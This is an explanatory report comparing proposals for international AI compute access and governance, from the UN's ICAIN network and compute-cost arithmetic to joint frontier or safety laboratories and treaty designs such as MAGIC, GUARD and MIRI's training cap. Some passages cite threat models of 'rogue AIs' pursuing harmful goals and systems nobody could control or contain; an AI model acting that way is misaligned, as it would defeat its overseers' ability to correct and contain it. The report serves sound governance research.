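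The ministry does not state how many hours ICAIN has granted, the figure that would best show whether the network matters. The size of Alps gives some idea of how much ICAIN could grant. Alps has over 10,000 GH200 chips, according to the Swiss AI Initiative, a national research programme that uses the machine. Each chip is roughly comparable to an H100 in training, so Alps can supply about 88 million chip-hours a year. The tier 0 country in the earlier example would rent 625,000 a year, less than 1 per cent of the total. But all 92 vulnerable states together would need about two thirds of the total, and Swiss scientists would be unlikely to give up that much.

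Switzerland's own researchers get a large amount of computing time on Alps. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* reports that the initiative allocated 8.5 million GPU hours in its third call for large projects. That is roughly a tenth of what Alps can deliver in a year. These hours are separate from anything ICAIN grants, although foreigners can compete for some of the programme's computing time. *Open Call*, from the Swiss science network Swissnex, invites applications from researchers "across Europe and beyond".

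An open competition may not reach the people the UN wants to help. The Swiss AI Initiative looks for projects that advance core AI capabilities and need a lot of compute, so established groups have an advantage. ICAIN could help by choosing applicants based on need and supporting them through partners such as Data Science Africa. Without figures on its grants, outsiders cannot tell how often it does this.

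Switzerland has continued to use AI as a theme of its diplomacy. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, President Guy Parmelin announced that the next summit would be in Geneva in 2027. Indian and Swiss participants also met in Bengaluru in early December 2026 to discuss cooperation on public AI infrastructure. IANS's *India, Switzerland look at closer ties on AI infrastructure* (2026) describes the meeting as a roundtable that explored opportunities, which stops short of an agreement to share machines.

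### Borrowed time or local machines

ICAIN lends time on machines in Europe. Guterres, by contrast, calls it "critical" that countries establish their own minimum compute infrastructure, open to the public and private sectors. The Advisory Body was closer to ICAIN's approach, proposing shared facilities and time-sharing, though it also hoped the network would lead to new national centres.

A very poor country can buy or borrow time on a computer abroad with little money at the start and without a reliable power grid at home. Running its own cluster of 100 H100s would take roughly 150 kilowatts day and night. The owner of the computer abroad also has to replace aging chips, so the country is not left with old ones.

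The main argument for local machines is control. The United Nations associates them with secure data storage, national autonomy and the freedom to adapt models to local conditions. A hospital may be unable or unwilling to send patient records abroad. A foreign supplier can raise its prices or close an account, and a country that shares its supercomputer may later need the capacity itself. Local facilities also give engineers a place to learn and a reason to stay in the country.

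The UN AI Advisory Body reports in a footnote that a company in the global South spent $70 million renting GPUs for a three-month training run, and its members thought that owning them "would have cost many times less". This is hard to accept as it stands. At $2 an hour, $70 million buys 35 million chip-hours, or about 16,000 chips running for three months. Buying that many chips at $30,000 each would cost nearly $500 million, about seven times the rent.

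Buying the chips saves money only if the company keeps using them afterwards. If it used them constantly for five years, three months' share of the purchase price would be about $24 million. That is a third of the rent, although electricity, buildings and staff would reduce the saving. A higher rental price would increase the saving, but it would still depend on years of steady use.

The same calculation favours renting for most tier 0 countries. If a chip costs $50,000, including networking, power equipment and a share of the building, the same money would rent one for 25,000 of the roughly 35,000 hours in four years. A locally owned chip would therefore have to be busy more than 70 per cent of the time to match the rental price, even before the centre paid for electricity and technicians. A new national centre with a handful of specialists is unlikely to keep its chips that busy.

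Control matters as well as cost. Guterres recommends "a minimal local compute capacity supplemented by cloud-based solutions" for tiers 0 and 1, and expects countries to move towards larger domestic facilities as they advance. This is sensible, although the country would still depend on foreign chipmakers. A few machines at home would be enough for teaching, sensitive data and small experiments, and the centre could rent a bigger cluster for the few weeks a year when it needed one.

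Compute credits suit this plan less well. Under the matching service, companies would charge no more than their costs, or at least less than the usual price, in return for access to new markets and a chance to recruit local talent. A start-up that builds its product on free credits may find it expensive to leave that cloud when the credits run out, and the donor may recruit the best local engineers. Both outcomes would undermine the autonomy and local expertise that Guterres wants to build. The fund could reduce these risks by paying in cash and letting each country choose its supplier.

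### Red lines without a training cap

None of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations would limit the compute used in a training run. In 2023 its members only asked what should trigger a "red line" in AI research, comparable to the ban on human cloning, and who would enforce it. By 2024 they had considered an international AI agency with powers to inspect and enforce, but they did not recommend one, because nobody had yet made the case for it.

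They did describe circumstances in which governments might need to reconsider, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, systems that investigators could not trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". All three concern what a system can do or who is responsible for it, so they do not translate directly into a number of FLOP.

The UN AI Advisory Body also raised the possibility of a future bargain between governments, but did not design one. If governments ever agreed on enforceable red lines, the agreement might include "formal CERN-like commitments" to collaborate on research and share its benefits. A fund that began as development aid could then become part of what countries received in return for accepting limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency works in a similar way, since its members accept inspections and receive help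 with peaceful nuclear technology.

Guterres's 2025 report contains no limit on training either, and its top tier requires a country to build the capacity to train large models. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP per run would not affect the tier 0 country in the example, which could not reach it even if it spent all four years of its compute on one model, but it could stop a tier 3 country from completing the last step. A limit of 1,000 chips per holder would not affect most new national centres either, but Alps, the machine ICAIN lends, would be ten times over the limit and need an exemption.

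## Academic designs for a joint frontier or safety laboratory

The UN's plans would bring basic AI capacity to countries that have almost none. Since 2023, researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies have designed institutions in which several states would jointly build or study the most advanced systems. Most of these designs would not restrict what outsiders train.

### Ho and colleagues' two institutions

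*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible international bodies. Two, a Frontier AI Collaborative and an AI Safety Project, would work directly with advanced AI systems. Several of its authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and both bodies might need those companies' models.

The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a public-private partnership to bring advanced AI systems to societies that commercial developers serve badly. A company's model may not support a country's language or may cost too much, or the company may restrict access to protect its secrets. The Collaborative could buy access from companies, pay them to develop more suitable systems, or build its own. Member states and development programmes would fund it. The proposal is partly modelled on Gavi, which negotiates bulk contracts with vaccine manufacturers.

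Ho and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that governments could offer membership as a reward for accepting stricter rules on AI, and that experts could use the Collaborative's systems to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure.

Ho and colleagues see two main obstacles to the Collaborative. First, access to AI does little for a country without the teachers, infrastructure and local businesses to use it, so the money might do more good in other development programmes. Second, general-purpose systems powerful enough for defence are also dangerous if misused. The Collaborative could restrict the movement of model weights and exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, but excluding states would reduce the number of people it serves. They leave open whether it could strike a workable balance.

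The AI Safety Project would do technical research on making advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse. It would have a large amount of compute, its own engineers, and negotiated access to leading companies' models. Ho and colleagues expect the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start it and more countries to join later. The project would publish its safety findings, while members could own or cheaply license any other valuable inventions.

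The project risks drawing safety researchers away from the companies building the systems. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that those companies might then do less safety research of their own. Both papers recommend dual appointments, which would keep researchers in touch with frontier development but also divide their time. A better reply is that the project's compute and international standing could attract people who would not otherwise work on safety.

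The other difficulty is access to models. Companies have good reason to refuse it, because visiting researchers might copy the weights, train an imitation on the model's outputs, or learn how the company built it. Ho and colleagues propose matching the access to the task. Researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities through an online interface. Mechanistic interpretability requires the weights, but an older and less sensitive model may be enough. This compromise would allow a lot of useful work, but researchers couldn't study the internals of the newest systems, where unfamiliar problems are most likely to appear.

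### Four purposes and three ways to share a model

Sastry and colleagues distinguish versions of a CERN for AI by purpose. A general version would provide computing resources for any large AI research project. A "CERN for Frontier AI" would train the most capable models, a "CERN for AI for Good" would work on public goods such as medicine and clean energy, and a "CERN for AI Safety" would study how to understand and control AI systems.

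The facility's purpose affects almost every other part of its design. The general version allocates access time and could spread its chips over several sites. The frontier version needs one very large cluster and protection against foreign intelligence services. Researchers in medicine or clean energy could often adapt existing models and might need neither.

Sastry and colleagues also describe three ways to share a finished model:

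1. The project keeps the weights, and customers in the participating countries use the model through an online service.
2. The project sends the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which run the model or adapt it.
3. The project publishes the weights once the risks seem low, perhaps because more capable models have overtaken it.

The Centre for Future Generations would begin with open models and restrict access as they became more dangerous, whereas Sastry and colleagues would restrict access to a model at first and relax the restrictions as it aged. Under their first option, whoever controls the project could cut off a member. Licensing the weights would remove that threat but create more places to steal them from. If twenty countries each had one licensee, a thief would need to break into only the least secure. Sastry and colleagues call the secure transfer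 of weights "an extremely challenging problem".

They are also wary of the power a single AI organisation would have, since an oppressive government might capture it. They find no widespread agreement on how to govern such an organisation.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who co-wrote both of those papers, proposes that a group of democracies fund a network of independent non-profit laboratories. He favours several laboratories because this would reduce the danger of centralised power. Their only mission would be to defend humanity against "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set safety standards and perhaps pool their compute. The rules would forbid the laboratories to use AI for military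 or economic dominance.

Bengio wants several laboratories so that if one of the democracies collapsed, or one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, the others could respond with systems of similar power. He also expects research to go faster when groups try different approaches and share their results. He rejects for-profit laboratories because investors would push for market share, and he wants governments to negotiate the funding jointly so that none can attach its own conditions.

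The laboratories would share their defensive methods and any advances in AI capabilities with one another but keep them secret from the rest of the world. They would pass safe applications, for example in medicine, to universities or industry.

These security rules conflict with the insurance. The laboratories can balance one another only if they have roughly the same capabilities, but then a spy in any of them can learn most of the network's secrets. The ban on seeking dominance would also be hard to enforce, because the laboratories would work closely with national security agencies, and a system that finds software flaws to repair them can also find flaws to exploit. Bengio relies on multilateral checks and balances but does not explain how they would detect a breach.

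### Intelsat and an American-led project

Bengio wants to prevent any country from dominating, whereas the research organisation Forethought assumes that the United States will join only if it largely stays in charge. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases its proposal for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI) on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks.

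Intelsat's members invested capital and paid for their use of the satellites. In return they received satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had established, managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

Votes depended on expected use, which initially gave the United States 60.1 per cent and guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so the United States could block anything but had to win over almost a third of its partners' votes. For some decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever.

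The founders agreed on all this within two years of the American law committing the country to a global system, partly because they signed interim terms and postponed the harder questions. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent.

AGI might make that bargain worse for the allies. They accepted a junior role in Intelsat because they expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, along with American bargaining power. Forethought concedes that the United States would be less willing to give up later influence if its lead in AI were growing. The decisive system might then exist before allies that had accepted weak interim terms could renegotiate them.

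Forethought also acknowledges that AGI would have far more important military uses than communications satellites. It suggests limiting membership to the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), or giving a few founders full access and later members less. It does not claim that a joint AGI project is desirable.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025) describes a US-led project that would be a partnership between the US government, its allies and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The closest precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and their contributions affect how much technology they receive and when. The US government would probably make the final decisions after consulting its partners, who could threaten to leave. The computing clusters would be in the United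 States, protected by American security agencies.

The partnership would begin by ordering next-generation chips for a pilot cluster and carrying out one frontier training run. If the pilot succeeded, the members would pay for larger ones. Belfield thinks a run of 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030, with tens of millions of H100-equivalents and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. The number of chips is plausible, since finishing such a run in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 32 million.

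Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security, behind the national project, and last on feasibility. The rankings are Belfield's own judgements, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

### Projects by middle powers

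In 2025 several groups asked what middle powers, countries such as Canada, France and Japan, could build together without American leadership.

In *Airbus for AI* (2025), Tan, Jackson and colleagues argue that research consortia modelled on CERN have the wrong incentives for making products and too little access to capital. They prefer the model of Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with American manufacturers. Their "Public AI Company" would bring together national laboratories and firms such as Mistral. The members would share *pre-training*, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general data. Each country would then adapt the model to its language, and would own that version and run it in local data centres. Governments could buy shares in the company, promise to use its services or give it public compute.

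Tan and colleagues want to start with ten people working for three months on existing open models. They budget 100,000 GPU-hours, or about $150,000. At 40 per cent utilisation, that would yield roughly 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about a two-thousandth of what LAION's proposed cluster could do in 90 days. Such a trial could show whether the laboratories can cooperate and whether anyone wants the product, but it would show very little about whether they could reach the frontier.

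An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) also calls for an "Airbus for AI", but the laboratory it proposes would release its base models as open source. That would help many more people, though governments could then benefit without paying. Tan and colleagues want to work with the open source community but insist that open source is not a business model.

The most ambitious of these plans is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Bengio and CAIRNE's Holger Hoos. "AI bridge powers" would contribute money, chips, data or staff to a partnership with a few core facilities. The partnership would train frontier models and try to avoid relying on foreign-owned compute. Its founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. Abecassis and colleagues assume licensing for illustration.

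The memo projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. A large group of rich countries could afford that, but it would start with relatively little compute. The memo cites an October 2025 count of known clusters, which found 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States.

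Abecassis and colleagues expected five EU Gigafactories to add more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. That now looks too optimistic, since the first chips at the large sites are not due until about the second half of 2028.

The memo's argument about talent also calls for caution. It counts 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers as working in, or originally from, countries other than the United States and China. That includes people who emigrated to America and may not want to return. A companion article, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, makes the stronger claim that these countries have most of the world's top researchers, which the count does not show.

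In *The Moonshot*, Leicht agrees that middle powers can be independent only if they compete at the frontier. But years of trying have not brought them close, and Leicht sees little sign of a business case for being second-best. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership need not lead the field. It could bet on neglected methods and sell reliable AI to industries that cannot tolerate errors. They add that even a failed attempt would leave behind skilled people and good datasets. However, governments could get the same people and datasets from a much cheaper programme. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* favours binding agreements on public purchasing, which would give AI suppliers large, dependable customers.

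The AI Alliance, an industry and research network, has already launched a small collaboration of this kind, Project Tapestry, to pool compute, data and researchers from several countries. According to AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition*, the participants include institutions from Switzerland, India, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, and about 30 people met in Paris in May.

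The designs differ most in who ends up with the finished model.

| Design | Who pays | Who uses it | Security | Who holds the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Member states and development programmes | Mainly underserved countries | Limits on membership and on moving weights | The Collaborative or its suppliers |
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Its founders, such as governments and AI companies | Safety researchers | Limited membership and separated information | The companies that provide access |
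| CERN for Frontier AI (Sastry and colleagues) | Participating states | Businesses and agencies in those states | Strong protection, including at licensees | The project, perhaps licensees, later the public |
| Laboratory network (Bengio) | Mostly democratic governments | The laboratories and national security agencies | Secrecy towards outsiders, sharing within the network | Each laboratory |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Members, as investors | Members, with benefits for others | Small membership or graded access | Undecided |
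| US-led partnership (Belfield) | The US, its allies and companies | The US first, then its partners | American agencies guard American sites | In practice, the US |
| Public AI Company (Tan and colleagues) | Governments and investors | Customers in each country | Not specified | Each country, for its own version |
| Bridge-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Members, in money or in kind | Members' governments and industries | Preference for members' own compute | For the founders to decide |

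### Keeping secrets in a joint project

Each additional member of a joint project gives more people access to dangerous technology. A reader commenting on a forum post of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests that a multilateral project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. Forethought lists the problem as future work.

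Belfield's best-known example of such a leak is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who passed atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. But Belfield adds that several Americans also spied for Moscow, so a purely American project would not have been safe either. The alternatives to a joint project are also vulnerable to leaks. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

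A joint project could therefore be more secure than today's companies, but the strictest security would hurt recruitment and slow research. Belfield says it might involve intrusive background checks, windowless rooms, a ban on personal devices and a requirement to get permission before attending conferences abroad. These conditions would be a particular problem for Abecassis and colleagues, who hope to attract scientists with transparency and democratic legitimacy.

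A safety laboratory might need similar rules. PYMNTS summarises an article proposing a joint AI laboratory with procedures borrowed from Biosafety Level 4 facilities, where scientists handle the most dangerous pathogens. Such procedures can exclude unauthorised people and keep model weights inside the laboratory, but they cannot stop visiting researchers from taking home what they learn about how a model works.

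### Whether a safety laboratory would avoid competing

The main objection to a public frontier project is that it would add one more developer trying to keep up. A laboratory limited to safety research seems to avoid this objection, but only if it does not train frontier models itself and its research does not make other developers' systems more powerful.

Ho and colleagues' project would meet the first condition as long as private companies gave it adequate access to their models. If they withdrew that access, the researchers would have to use older models or train their own, and they might be tempted to train their own because the project would have a large supply of compute. Bengio's network does not meet the condition. Its defensive systems have to surpass the rogue AIs they oppose, so the network would be in the race to build more capable AI, though under different rules.

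The second condition is harder to satisfy. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and Abecassis and colleagues regard reliable AI as an unmet market need. Ho and colleagues expect the Safety Project to produce commercially valuable inventions and to expand the ways people can safely deploy AI. Secrecy would reduce how much the research helps competitors, but it would also keep safety methods from the companies that need them.

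A laboratory that trained no frontier models of its own would not add a competitor, but it could still speed up the existing ones. That may be acceptable if its methods reduce risk more than they raise capability. It could favour work that is much more useful to regulators than to developers, such as testing for dangerous abilities. It would still depend on companies for models to study, and a company that disliked its findings could end its access unless a law or contract prevented it.

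### Whether pooling slows the race

Supporters of joint frontier projects often argue that pooling would reduce the pressure to take risks. For this to work, four things must be true:

1. Developers neglect safety because they fear that a rival will get ahead.
2. A joint project leaves fewer serious rivals, or gives its members a comfortable lead.
3. The members use that lead to be more careful.
4. Outsiders do not speed up in response.

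The first is plausible. Belfield points to companies' shareholders and limited cash, and to governments' hopes of national advantage, as reasons to hurry.

The second depends on who joins. If the leading American companies merged their frontier work, there would be fewer rivals. The middle powers have no leading developers to merge, so a successful partnership between them would add a rival. Belfield's pilot would work with the existing companies, which could continue their own projects alongside it.

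The third depends on what members want from the project. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a joint project could halt temporarily if any participant had serious safety concerns. In Belfield's version, the American government could probably override such concerns. Tan and colleagues want their proposed company's survival to depend on competing with products such as ChatGPT, which would put it under the same competitive pressure as other developers. Abecassis and colleagues hope for a "race to the top", in which other developers adopt responsible practices to compete for scarce researchers. This could happen if enough researchers cared more about safety than about pay and compute, but they don't estimate how many do.

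The fourth is the weakest if China is excluded. Belfield argues that Beijing would be less afraid of a surprise attack by an alliance than by one country, because a president would struggle to persuade allies and companies to take part in secret. But the project is also supposed to give the allies a clear lead over China, and a lead large enough for them to relax would also alarm Beijing.

Sastry and colleagues suggest including rival countries. Each would invest more as the others did, and the more it committed, the less it could have left for a secret project. This requires a reliable count of each country's compute. On the October 2025 figures, the United States could have contributed 500,000 H100-equivalents and kept 579,000, more than twice China's total.

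Ho and colleagues offer a different mechanism, which they call speculative. A neutral coalition with its own advanced AI could calm the race by making it less disastrous for a country to lose, because the winner would not have all the power. The coalition would have to stay close to the frontier for this to work, and the leaders might respond by trying to pull further ahead.

Pooling is therefore unlikely to slow the race unless the project includes most of the leading developers or can stop the others. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) similarly attributes most of the expected benefit to a monopoly on AGI development and to preventing a dictatorship in the leading country. Under its proposal, the project's members would ban frontier training outside the project.

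A training cap would also change the case for pooling. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP per run would rule out the frontier training that Belfield and the bridge-power memo propose, while most of the AI Safety Project's work could continue. At 40 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the largest permitted run would cost about $14 million, which a single middle power could easily afford. Under an effective cap, middle powers would no longer need to pool billions to keep up with the frontier, though they might still share data, staff and the cost of failed experiments.

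## Designs that assume a limit on frontier training

A few proposals start from a cap on frontier training and add a joint institution. Most of them would exempt that institution from the cap, making it the world's only frontier developer. The proposals rarely describe a joint facility that is also subject to the cap and guarantees everyone some compute below it.

### Exemption or entitlement

If governments ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but exempt a joint facility they build, the facility becomes the only developer allowed to exceed that limit, and everyone else depends on what its staff release.

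If the governments hold the facility to the same limit, they can share out its machine time among universities, companies and public bodies. This would be guaranteed access under a cap if three conditions held:

1. The cap binds everyone, including the facility.
2. The facility keeps compute available for work below the cap.
3. Each eligible user has a right to a stated amount, which the operator cannot refuse at its discretion.

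A right to a stated amount goes further than ordinary access time, which public computing centres often award by competition.

A guarantee could be fairly cheap. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10²² FLOP takes about 7,000 hours on one H100 chip, or $14,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Giving 10,000 research groups that much compute a year would occupy about 8,000 chips and cost roughly $140 million annually. Cost is therefore unlikely to be why the idea is so rare. A more likely reason is that people who design caps mainly worry about catastrophe, while people who design public clusters mostly don't expect a cap.

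### MAGIC and its monopoly

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out a full proposal for a sole developer of advanced AI. A treaty would outlaw such development everywhere except in MAGIC, a single secure facility. The paper suggests a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run. A run of that size would cost about $1.4 million on the same assumptions. Companies could still build narrow systems for tasks such as medical imaging or fraud detection.

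Cloud companies would enforce the limit first, since they already track the size of their customers' training runs. Governments would order them to block runs above the limit and would check that other governments did the same. Developers can also buy their own AI chips, so members would later track those too. Members would withhold chips, designs and manufacturing equipment from countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

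*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) adds a lower limit but gives no figure for it. Between the two limits, a company could train a model only after convincing a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. MAGIC would certify the regulators, set both limits and revise them as algorithms improved. Member states would discuss changes at least once a year, but MAGIC would make the decision and so control the extent of its own monopoly.

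Inside the facility, researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to reproduce their abilities in systems they could interpret and prove safe. They would move slowly to more capable systems if this succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for new evidence.

MAGIC would recruit AI experts from around the world, subject to background checks. They would sign non-disclosure agreements, could face prison for breaking them, and could not join similar projects after leaving. Member states would support MAGIC collectively, but Hausenloy and colleagues do not give a budget or a formula for contributions. They suggest Singapore as an example of a neutral site.

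MAGIC would begin with narrow systems for problems such as cancer and give the scientific findings to every member, because sharing information costs almost nothing. If general-purpose systems later proved safe, members could deploy them and would share the income equitably, though the proposal again gives no formula. Countries outside the treaty would get no share.

Hausenloy and colleagues come closest to guaranteeing access in a footnote, where they suggest that in "some versions" MAGIC could run a "compute bank", a central stock of computing power that people could use remotely while its operators monitored what they did. They do not specify who could use it, how much computing power each user could have, or whether the operators could turn people away.

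Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty for the cap itself in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. *Taking control* envisaged most of the major AI powers signing within a year of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but there was no treaty by then.

### The Island, GUARD and a laboratory with a ceiling

Six months before the MAGIC paper, the technology investor Ian Hogarth sketched a similar idea in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023). He imagined an "Island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, where researchers could try to build "God-like AI", his term for a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously. Governments would forbid all other attempts, and a system could leave the Island for commercial use only once it was provably safe.

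Hogarth saw CERN as a precedent for giving such research to an intergovernmental body with no profit motive. He defined the Island's boundary by the kind of system and gave no FLOP figure. Outsiders might eventually buy finished products, but he did not promise them compute.

Miotti and several co-authors later proposed a three-phase plan in *A Narrow Path* (2024). Countries would first pass laws meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then create international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing those laws. Finally, scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that people can control. The plan's joint research body is the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD).

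On the forum LessWrong, one reader described the plan's core as a variant of an AI Manhattan Project with "a ban on competitors", which would make GUARD the sole developer. Another suggestion was that GUARD sell shares and model subscriptions to make the plan more acceptable to industry. Outsiders would then get finished models, but shareholders would have a reason to press for faster releases.

One of the plan's conditions, besides its compute limits, is that AIs may not improve other AIs. When a reader called this too strict, the planners replied that it covers only "found systems", which come from mathematical optimisation, and not code that people write. Another reader pointed out that nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, comes from such optimisation.

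*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more graduated scheme. Low-risk AI would need no international coordination, and higher-risk AI would need a licence. Developers could build and run very high-risk AI only inside an international joint laboratory. Nobody, including the laboratory, could build AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed. MAGIC would have no such external limit and would rely on its own commitment to stop.

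Forethought's 2026 proposal for an international AGI project belongs in the same group, because its members would ban frontier training outside the project.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its name from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's December 1953 address to the UN General Assembly. It proposes that the United States and its democratic allies commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and using measures such as export controls on chips to stop outsiders from undercutting the first two commitments. The proposal has no fixed training cap or joint developer, so it fits neither definition.

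Eisenhower's plan was closer to guaranteed access. The nuclear powers would contribute uranium to an international agency, which would allocate it for medicine, farming and electricity. Under an AI equivalent, governments would contribute chip-hours for others to use. The nuclear precedent is discouraging, though, because supplier countries mostly bypassed the agency and dealt directly with their customers, and the agency became better known for inspections.

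Belfield also proposes using access to chips as a reward for regulating frontier AI. Under the proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation, though this permission would be of little use to a country that could not afford the chips.

### A ban without a joint developer

Critics of joint development at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies extreme risks from AI, have proposed a much more detailed cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress, possibly for decades, towards *superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

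| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve; only approved methods |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above this limit. People would be allowed to keep running these models, many of which are open and cannot be recalled, but not to retrain them extensively.

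The coalition's technical body could authorise exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Exceptions depend on a run's purpose, so no institution has a monopoly on large runs. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) describes the same arrangement.

Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. A company or public laboratory could still own any number of chips, even 100,000, and run existing models on them, provided that inspectors could verify the use. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

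### Why the draft also restricts research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability threefold each year. To hold capability constant, the cap would have to fall just as fast:

cap after *t* years = 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ

After four years the cap would be about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost about $17,000 at today's assumed price. Eventually a home computer could exceed it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, equaled about two years of average progress.

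Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering MAGIC's threshold over time. That would ban more and more ordinary research, and a sudden advance could still come faster than the threshold was lowered. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research on better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, while allowing work on applications such as drug discovery. If those restrictions worked, the cap could stay roughly where it was. If they didn't, the head of the technical body could immediately tighten the limits for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change.

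Enforcing the research restrictions would be much harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But a small group working on a new method wouldn't need a large cluster or a well-known employer, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such groups would be hard to detect.

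### What other countries would receive

The United States and China would initially make up the coalition's Executive Council. Each would have a veto, and together they would fund the coalition's regular budget. That budget would cover administering and verifying the agreement, but not a joint laboratory or public cluster.

The draft would allow other members to buy and use AI chips under supervision, without guaranteeing them any. The tier 0 country in the UN example would need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector to train its small language model, which takes about 4 × 10²² FLOP. But it could adapt an existing open model with 70 billion weights on about 24 billion tokens without approval, and that would probably be enough for its farming adviser.

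In a follow-up post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI's technical governance team describes access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses as a "natural carrot" for joining. Wealthier members would also give poorer ones technical assistance and help with costs. The post does not specify an amount of compute or a procedure for claiming it.

The offer may also be less attractive than it sounds. The draft bars non-members from owning supervised chips, but according to its notes, they could still rent them over the cloud unless the coalition tightened the rules. Members could access one another's models only with the owner's consent. A country that withdrew would have to give up or disable every cluster above the 16-chip limit, including any public facility it had built.

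An appendix to the draft outlines a gradual route to the full agreement. It mentions "pooled resource mechanisms" that would spare countries the cost of fully independent AI programmes, and later "shared research infrastructure". Either could become a guaranteed-access facility, but Scher and colleagues do not develop the ideas.

Two proposals from July 2026 do not rely on a single developer. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay recommending a verified slowdown between the United States and China, which would spread the path to superintelligence over perhaps a decade while several companies in several countries continued to scale up slowly. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) proposes three-layer governance and starts from states' spending on national compute. This spending increases the number of sites a cap would have to cover, but also the compute that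 governments could share under that cap.

### How the designs compare

None of the main designs fully meets the definition of guaranteed access. MAGIC's compute bank would combine a cap with a central facility, but it gives nobody a right to use the facility. MIRI's post proposes access as an incentive but also states no entitlement to it.

| Design | Limit on others | Who may exceed it | Compute for others | Sole developer | Guaranteed access |
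|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 10²⁴ FLOP per run, falling over time | MAGIC | Perhaps a compute bank; no amount | Yes | No |
| The Island | Ban on "God-like AI"; no figure | The Island | None specified | Yes | No |
| GUARD | Ban on competitors | GUARD | None specified | Yes | No |
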